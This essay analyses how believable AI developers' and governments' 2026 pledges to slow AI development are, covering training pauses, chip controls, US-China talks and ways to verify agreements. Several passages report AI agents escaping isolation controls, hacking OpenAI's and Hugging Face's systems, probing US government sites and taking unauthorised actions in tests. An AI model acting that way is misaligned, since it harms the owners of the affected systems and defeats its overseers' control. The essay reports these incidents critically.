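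King and Lenox also found that companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join the programme. The usual worry about arms treaties is the opposite, that they may attract countries that never wanted the weapons. Companies with poor records had more to gain from the programme's good name, and it had no explicit penalties to deter them. AI pledges could also attract companies with poor records, although a similar statistical test would be difficult with so few leading developers.

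### The weight of the next promise

A broken promise is evidence about whether a developer is sincere. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is 60 percent likely to be sincere, and that a sincere developer would break a certain promise 20 percent of the time, while an opportunistic one would break it 80 percent of the time. If the developer breaks the promise, the rival's estimate should fall to 27 percent. The reports about OpenAI's computing pledge justify some loss of trust, though less than a proven breach would. Anthropic's late tests justify very little, because a sincere company could easily miss a deadline by three days.

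Openly revising a promise before it applies reveals less about a company's sincerity, because sincere companies also have reasons to revise. If sincere companies would do so 50 percent of the time and opportunists 60 percent, a rival's estimate of the chance that the company is sincere would fall only from 60 to 56 percent. The rival's estimate of how long the next promise will last should fall further. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted 29 months, and its own executives and board could end it. Anthropic only has to publish a revision by the day it takes effect, whereas Japan had to give two years' notice to leave the naval treaty.

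Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says some observers concluded from Anthropic's rewrite of the policy that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. They asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. The rewrite gives other companies an excuse, and it is some evidence about their commitments too, since they face the same competition. But it is weaker evidence about promises that already allow for what rivals do, because Anthropic said it rewrote its policy to take rivals into account.

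Vague promises barely change a rival's estimate of whether a developer can be trusted, since an opportunist can make them as easily as anyone and never has to break them. They can still do harm if critics react only to visible reversals, because companies will then learn to avoid specific promises. Anthropic, for example, was criticised for withdrawing a promise that Google DeepMind had never made in such strong terms.

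## What did the slowdown steps of 2026 cost the developers who took them?

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in 2026, so rivals can now judge them by their actions as well as their promises. Most of the halts followed accidents, and they lasted only weeks.

### From requests to delays

In June Anthropic asked only that the world have the option of a pause. An accident at OpenAI the next month made the question more urgent. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, to test how well they could hack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the agents got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, another AI company, which nobody had told them to attack. The attack surprised OpenAI officials, according to Reuters' *OpenAI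 slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this and similar incidents prompted the July statement by employees of AI companies. The signatories asked the US government to support developing tools for slowing AI, but did not ask their own employers to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours.

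On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing, had "critical" hacking abilities. Its Preparedness Framework therefore required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

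About two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

In an essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing the whole industry. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

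A few days later, Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, and that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). On 25 September OpenAI again halted training of its latest models. Hours earlier it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). The company said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. Another agent had escaped a test environment on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI abandoned the training run involved, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, but ChatGPT stayed available throughout. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described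 the stronger barriers behind which the company was resuming training.

Anthropic was speeding up in the meantime. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The research group Epoch AI reported that the model scored 174 on an index combining many tests, beating the previous record of 169. Ten days later Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

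In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026) described the wait as experimental in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants a law to set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

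In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, it would stop.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future* the same day. They call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it should become. Supporting such a limit does not commit a developer to slowing down now, because the developer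 could still advance at full speed until it reached the limit.

### What each step cost

The table separates what the two companies did from what they promised and what they asked of others. It uses Quek's four kinds of cost.

| Step | Status | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training halts | Done | Sunk |
| OpenAI's closer monitoring of its agents | Done, and continuing | Installment |
| Anthropic's training halt in the summer | Done | Sunk |
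| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | Under way | Sunk |
| Anthropic's pause in releasing new advanced models | Under way | Installment, in lost sales |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Promised, as an experiment | Installment |
| Anthropic's promise to stop if AI cannot be built safely | Promised | Tied hands, but loosely |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | Asked of lawmakers | None yet |
| Limits on superintelligence | Proposed by OpenAI | None yet |

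OpenAI said its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. It gave no figures for its other costs, but said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays". In August, many of its research tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

Neither company has made a strongly binding commitment. Anthropic would face no fixed penalty for ending its experiment after one model, and only Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. Its promise to stop depends on what its leaders believe, so a rival could never prove that Anthropic had broken it.

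### How much time the steps bought

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, for example, the delay would halve its lead.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks Anthropic's postponement of one training run will hardly slow the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates a median delay of only two to three days in dangerous capabilities, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic did not stop its research, so it can presumably start the run in January with better methods than it had in November.

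Both men may be right, because they are measuring different things. Customers will notice that a model is six weeks late, and Anthropic may lose sales. A rival who fears being left behind for good cares more about when Anthropic will have much more powerful AI, and Lifland estimates that this date barely changes.

The project's model forecasts when AI will reach milestones, with and without a given restriction. One milestone is AI that matches the best human AI researchers, so that companies can fully automate AI research. A later one is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the model forecasts a delay of about two weeks to the first milestone and four weeks to the second. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These are medians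 of wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait are also based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

A wait delays research by less than its own length, because the company can keep using its older models. Suppose an older model lets researchers work three times as fast as they could alone, and a new one four times as fast. In a 14-day wait, they do 42 days' worth of unaided work instead of 56. With the new model, they need three and a half days to do the missing 14 days' worth. But the same delay recurs with each new model, so four such waits would put them two weeks behind.

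Amodei also supports the wait because it lets people study a new model before it helps build the next one. Even two weeks would give them some time to do this, which is a safety benefit whether or not the wait slows Anthropic much.

These steps, however, gain far less time than Amodei says he wants. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He expected to get that time through coordination, not from Anthropic alone, but Lifland estimates that even Amodei's proposed law would add only a few months.

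Anthropic's faster research also outweighs its delay. Anthropic did not stop completely, but even a company that stopped for six weeks would do about 1.8 times as much work as last year if it worked twice as fast (2 × 46/52).

### Would an opportunist have done the same?

OpenAI's halts are weak evidence that it wants to slow down, because even an opportunist would stop to fix its systems after its agents had attacked another company. Suppose a rival thinks OpenAI is equally likely to be sincere or an opportunist, and expects a sincere developer to halt training after such an attack 95 percent of the time and an opportunist to do so 80 percent of the time. The halt then raises the rival's estimate that OpenAI is sincere from 50 to 54 percent.

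OpenAI's treatment of Astra is better evidence, at least that the company will follow its own rules when they cause delay. It applied the stricter safeguards when it could not rule out that the model was critically dangerous, though an opportunistic company might have waited for firmer proof.

No accident forced Anthropic to postpone its run in November, so its delay is harder to explain away. But Amodei said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company intent on winning the race would also want a model that does what it is told, and would want to protect the weights because anyone who steals them gets the model without having to train it.

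The timing may also have been convenient for Anthropic. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader asked whether it was "safety-washing". The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using such a public statement to hide that it was racing, someone inside would probably expose it. That is a reason to doubt that the delay is fake, but even a real delay can require little sacrifice.

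A third reader, RogerDearnaley, pointed to another step in Amodei's essay. Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safe. Like cancelling an order for chips, this is a bigger sacrifice for a company that means to race, so it could help to identify which companies are sincere in calling for a slowdown. How strong a signal it is depends on how many researchers move and whether they stay in safety work.

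Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause may cost Anthropic sales, but it need not slow its research, since a company can keep improving models it does not sell. An opportunistic company might even prefer to withhold its best model so that competitors cannot learn from it. Anthropic also announced the pause three weeks after it began selling its record-setting model.

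Those who call for a slowdown gain from being believed whether or not they are sincere, so a step that requires very little sacrifice doesn't show that they are. One LessWrong reader made a similar point in Amodei's defence. He did not expect Anthropic to fake a pause now, because it would lose its reputation for a very minor gain, but he did not extend this to the last few months before superintelligence. A rival has most to fear in those months, and good behaviour in 2026 reveals little about how a developer would act then.

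Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing to China. Such a pause would be a much bigger sacrifice for a developer than postponing one run, so an opportunist would be much less willing to accept it. A sincere company would also hesitate if it expected its rivals to carry on.

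Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the summer's halts were a good first step. But he said pacing needs to be predictable and verifiable, not a series of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Predictability also affects credibility, because a rival can plan around a wait that follows every new model but learns of a voluntary halt only when the company chooses to announce it, which may be after the halt has ended.

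### Commercial motives

When Anthropic raised the option of a global pause in June, some critics suspected a financial motive and called the proposal cover for its coming stock listing, according to The Executive Brief, a news summary. The employees' statement in July drew accusations of virtue signalling, naivety about China and regulatory capture (companies shaping rules to suit themselves), according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves.

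Anthropic's stock listing explains some of its calls better than others. A company about to sell shares may want to look both responsible and powerful, and warning that its products could soon be dangerous does both. But Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after it had sold the shares, too late to help the sale. The company still cares about its share price, which rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have caused the rise, but investors evidently did not think the delay would do the company serious harm. OpenAI was also reportedly preparing a listing in September, so its calls remain open to the suspicion that they were meant to help sell shares.

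Amodei's proposed law might also do little to restrain the leading companies. He wants the government to be able to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises a related scheme, under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under pressure to let progress continue would probably approve dangerous models. Companies would then carry on much as before "with a stamp of approval". If he is right, a developer could sincerely support such a law, comply with it and hardly slow down. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which would restrict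 a leading developer even if auditors approved its models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 between two essays on slowing down, which is the most obvious conflict between its words and its conduct. Amodei answers that pacing never meant halting. In September he had written that progress would still seem fast, and Anthropic had probably done much of the work on the model by then, so the release broke no promise. But if pacing allows a record-setting model eight weeks after the first essay, rivals need to know what it would rule out.

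Amodei also replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, only partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. Any company would look sincere if judged only by its favourable cases.

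Mowshowitz's larger objection is to Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy, in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei admits that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he says it also works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could set an example from second place without pushing others to race. Choosing second place would be a strong signal, because an opportunist wants above all to be first.

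Anthropic's defenders reply that one company cannot slow the field and might make the outcome worse by trying. In RogerDearnaley's example, things have about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops AI quickly and 60 percent if someone else does, so Anthropic would be wrong to stop alone. But rivals may think the same about themselves, and if every company believes it is the safest, each has a reason to keep racing.

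The example also doesn't show that six weeks is the right length for a delay. Suppose Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, so the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 percent. A longer delay that cut its chance of being first to 45 percent would still be worthwhile if the extra care raised its odds of success from 80 to a little over 82 percent (0.45 × 82.2 + 0.55 × 60 = 70). A company that cares mainly about the outcome might therefore accept a real loss of position. The defence justifies Anthropic in not stopping altogether, but it doesn't settle how much more the company could slow down.

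### Should employees carry more weight?

Both executives and employees signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer. Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, so they may have some of the same commercial motives as executives, although they might seem more believable because they do not have to win over investors.

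Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic risked little by signing, since both companies backed the statement almost at once. Signing may have taken more courage at Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks each company should set its own pace. The signers there include Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research. Their signatures are stronger evidence of concern than Amodei's, because signing went against their employer's position. Zhao added that society might not be ready for how fast AI is progressing.

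The request was modest, since someone could sign it and keep working at full speed. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a personal comment, describing a deadly race that no company or country is willing to leave unilaterally. Someone who sincerely wants a slowdown but distrusts rivals might say this, but an opportunist could give the same excuse.

Employees' signatures are better evidence of the danger than of their companies' plans. Employees work with unreleased models, so their belief that AI research may soon be automated deserves attention. But colleagues share information and influence one another, so the 1,386 signatures are not independent judgements. Most of the signatories also cannot decide when a training run starts.

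They may still influence those who can. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the training halts at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result of the statement. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, called the halts a possible success story but hoped that companies would next time act before an accident. The accidents are the simpler explanation, since OpenAI stopped some of its work immediately after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's delay in November came closer to the early action Roon had hoped for.

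The statement may matter most for what rivals learn about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps to establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate. That could ease the doubts about each other that make even sincere developers race. Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI can now see that senior researchers at the other company publicly share their concern.

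## How believable are the American and Chinese governments?

By early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had promised to slow AI development. American officials openly reject the idea. Chinese officials say they want brakes on AI, but have not said what China itself would stop doing. Rivals can still look at whether each government's words and conduct suggest it would make and keep such a promise.

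### Washington wants to stay ahead

President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay within a day by playing down calls for his administration to slow AI development. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that AI companies should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, takes Johnson's and Bessent's remarks from Reuters.

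These statements are easy to believe. In the payoff example, sincere callers and opportunists both do better when their rival holds back, so neither has a reason to announce falsely that it will race. Politicians may sound more determined than they are to impress voters, but the administration's conduct matches its words. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the administration's achievements, including private investment in AI infrastructure and agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on the military's classified networks. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that American officials rejected global governance of AI at the summit in February. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that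 Trump also opposed global rules in November.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

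The agreement had no deadlines until 3 December, when the government's AI task force met the signatories. Each company agreed to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December, and to hire an outside auditor to do the same. Companies face no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

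None of these terms limits how fast a company may develop AI. Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed an industry-wide slowdown, could sign as easily as Anthropic. The accord may still help later, because auditors who already know a company could more easily check whether it was slowing down. The White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, although the vice president has said he prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

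Even a strict American review of AI models would not reassure Beijing if its terms were secret. The administration has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump in September to publish the framework.

### Beijing wants brakes but has named none

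China's foreign ministry responded to the September calls by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan.

The state-run Global Times argued that Amodei's call for a slowdown and Johnson's rejection of one were both meant to keep the United States ahead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no company would slow down.

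The newspaper is right that a slowdown combined with the chip controls Amodei wants would help preserve an American lead. But if Washington had wanted to trick China into slowing down, endorsing Amodei's call would have worked better than rejecting it. The public disagreement suggests that the companies and the government were not working together, though the companies may still have had selfish motives.

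The Chinese government's objections to the calls to slow AI are also weak evidence that it would not exploit an American slowdown. If it hoped to catch up while the United States held back, it would have had reason to welcome the calls. But Chinese officials may have objected mainly to the chip controls, or expected American companies to keep racing whatever China said.

At the end of September Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, took a warmer tone. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports that he told Newsweek the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race". He did not name any limit that China would accept. In the same interview he defended open models, which anyone can download and modify. Nobody can recall such a model once it is released, so effective brakes might have to include limits on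 release.

China's other proposals mostly concern who should write the rules. It wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), and its leader, Xi Jinping, has called for a governance framework among developing countries. Neither proposal would require China to train its models more slowly.

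Meanwhile, China is building its own AI industry. A 2017 State Council plan aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the "AI Plus" policy of 2025 aims for more than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and devices by then. China could pursue the adoption target with existing models, but it would struggle to become the world's leading innovator while holding back AI development. In 2024 the government set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan. Bessent said this November that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind in chips.

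### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump hosted Xi at the White House on 24 September. The two governments agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Their officials had just held a first session during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither side committed to slowing AI development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

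玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that American and Chinese negotiators ran short of time and planned to discuss specific issues in November. It recommends that they first define a serious risk, then settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report one.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two sides had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later they had still not announced a date for the round. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said this meeting would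 advance the dialogue, so the governments may count their discussions there as the round. But a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the round as scheduled for that month.

In Shenzhen the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The agreement does not address how fast AI is developed. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he said that American companies needed to maintain their lead.

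### What a hotline can show

A channel for reporting AI incidents could prevent a war that neither side wants. Suppose AI agents escape from an American company and break into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's in July. Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked it, and a prompt explanation might stop it from retaliating. For this to work, officials must know when to call and how to respond to a call. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for either, according to EconoTimes.

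But opportunists also want to avoid an accidental war, so agreeing to a hotline is weak evidence that a government wants to slow down. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a government is sincere, and that 90 percent of sincere governments and 85 percent of opportunists would agree to a hotline. An agreement would raise the estimate to only 41 percent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, and the Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads that year to about 40,000 by 1986.

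How a government uses the channel could reveal more than its agreement to create it. A government that reported an accident at a leading company would be giving something up, because the report might be embarrassing and might show a rival how capable the company's unreleased models are.

A government can only report incidents it knows about. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. Australia's government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age. If companies are that slow to tell affected governments, a hotline between Washington and Beijing could go unused even when both governments intend to use it.

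### Do chip controls spoil a call to slow down?

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety could look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power, ABC News reports. Some critics go further and say these restrictions leave American calls for a slowdown with no credibility. They think a country that asks its rival to slow down while cutting off its supply of chips must want a weaker rival more than it wants safer AI.

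Defenders of export controls can reply that the controls create the lead American companies need, since they can safely slow down alone only by as much as they are ahead. A government that sincerely wanted to slow down but distrusted China would therefore want the controls as much as an opportunistic one would, so imposing them is little evidence of whether a government is sincere.

China can learn more from how the United States uses its lead. Suppose the controls add three months to it. If American developers then take three months longer over their next models, China is no further behind than it would have been without the controls. If they continue at full speed, the controls have only kept them ahead. Amodei proposes to use some of the lead for safety, but he does not make American policy. Bessent calls the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks,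 which is a reason to keep all of it.

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new limits cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. They came during a scandal in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Beijing would find it hard to tell how much the decision reflected AI strategy rather than a response to the scandal.

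The controls may also change what China wants. In the payoff example, a sincere rival values mutual restraint at 4 and racing alone at 3. If a slowdown under chip controls would leave China stuck in second place, mutual restraint might be worth only 2.5 to it, and it would rather race alone. But the controls also make racing harder. If they cut the value of racing alone to 2, China would still prefer mutual restraint. The effect of the controls on China's preference depends on whether a shortage of chips hurts it more in a race or in a slowdown. Training stronger models takes a great many chips, which suggests the shortage would hurt more in a race. However, China also needs chips to run AI throughout its economy, and would still be short of them if both countries slowed down.

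Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for a slowdown it could verify. This would give China more reason to slow down, but also more reason to make a false promise. Yoder's argument about rising powers is a reason to keep some of the controls whatever China promises. As a compromise, Washington could relax the controls in stages, each after China had complied for some time.

### Should the United States pause first?

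Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research before it has a deal, partly to convince China that it is serious. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If so, the United States needs China's cooperation, and one of the two countries has to act first.

Moving first can reduce the trust needed to pause. If the United States visibly pauses first, a sincere China knows it has done so and does better by pausing too, which gives it 4 in the payoff example, than by racing, which gives it 3. The United States then gets 4 if China is sincere and 0 if China is an opportunist, compared with 2 from an open race. Pausing first is therefore worthwhile if there is at least an even chance that China is sincere, whereas pausing when both decide at once requires two-thirds confidence.

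If the United States can resume quickly, it can accept lower odds that China is sincere. Suppose it notices that China is still racing and restarts in time to get 1 instead of 0. Then a one-in-three chance that China is sincere is enough (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2).

The main objection to an American pause is that China would use the time to catch up. If the American lead is six months and China keeps working at the same speed, a three-month pause would halve the lead. China would gain less if its developers partly depend on American progress. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, a technique called distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If a third of China's progress came from copying new American models, China would gain only two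 months during a three-month pause.

A pause might fail to persuade anyone, as Gorbachev's unilateral halt to nuclear tests did at first. China might suspect that American companies were secretly continuing their research, or had paused only to fix their security after an accident.

Lifland's fallback, to resume slowly if talks fail and try to slow China down by other means, limits the damage. But an opportunistic China would then have a reason to prolong the talks without agreeing to anything. A fixed end date would prevent this, and a three-month limit would cap the loss at half of a six-month lead. A shorter pause is also a weaker signal, though, because an opportunist would lose less by pausing.

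Pausing first is therefore reasonable for a government that can monitor China's actions and thinks China may well be sincere. The current American government has shown no interest in doing so.

### Who can make a promise for a country?

American policy on AI can change quickly. In May Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight because he had concerns about it, and less than two weeks later he signed another (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The Treasury and Commerce departments have disagreed over chip restrictions, though Bessent played this down by saying that all officials were committed to following Trump's instructions. Beijing therefore has more reason to believe a promise from Trump than one from his officials, but only while he keeps to it.

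Elections make American promises even less durable. At their Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029. But elections can also make a country more willing to slow down. The Republicans lost ground in November's midterm elections, so Johnson's opposition to a moratorium may matter less in the new Congress.

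Xi does not face elections, so he could keep a promise for longer than an American president. He could also abandon it without explaining himself to an opposition party or a free press. American companies and officials quarrel in public, which makes their government look unreliable but would also make it harder for the country to race in secret.

Both countries also depend on private developers. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai released models this summer that were nearly as good as the best American ones. Beijing has more power over these companies than Washington has so far chosen to use over OpenAI or Anthropic, so it could probably carry out a slowdown more easily if it wanted one. An American company can slow down while its government urges it to stay ahead, so China should treat Anthropic's six-week delay as evidence about Anthropic rather than the United States.

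Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that the federal government might be slow to cooperate with China, but that California could go first and build trust. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there, so a state law could restrain two of the leading developers. But California cannot make a treaty with China or relax the chip controls, and Congress could override its law.

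## Could outsiders tell if a pledge were broken?

Before trusting a pledge to slow AI, a rival needs to know that known projects are keeping to the limit and that there are no hidden ones. Inspectors at Anthropic's offices can help with the first problem, but they would learn nothing about a secret government data centre. Satellites and spies might find the data centre, but they reveal little about what researchers are doing inside a known site.

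Outsiders can't tell from release dates whether a company has stopped developing more powerful models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did so would look from outside as if it had stopped, even while its best model wrote code and ran experiments for the next one. Anthropic responded to the report that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

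Testing a model just before release has the same blind spot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour and wants to work inside AI companies, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion, but the order of events supports it.

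### Five ways to look

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 technical review by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways governments could check an agreement: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips, but nobody has yet built or stress-tested much of the technology. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a technical review by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the same year, reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that states could verify many agreements without speculative technical advances.

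| Method | What it can see | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models, internal data, staff | Projects elsewhere, and whatever the company withholds | In use at Anthropic; starting at OpenAI |
| Chip and data-centre monitoring | Where large numbers of chips are and how much power they use | What the chips are computing; small sites | Satellite images and sales records exist; most devices for chips do not |
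| Records of training runs | How a company divides its computing power | Chips left out of the records | Detailed proposals |
| Intelligence gathering | Hidden projects and private plans | Well-kept secrets | In use, but governments rarely share the evidence |
| Whistleblowers | Breaches that insiders recognise | Projects with few or loyal staff | Depends on legal protection |

Using several detection methods helps a lot if they are independent. If each of six methods had only a 30 percent chance of exposing a hidden project, together they would have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁶). But a government that moved a project underground and staffed it with soldiers would weaken several of the methods at once.

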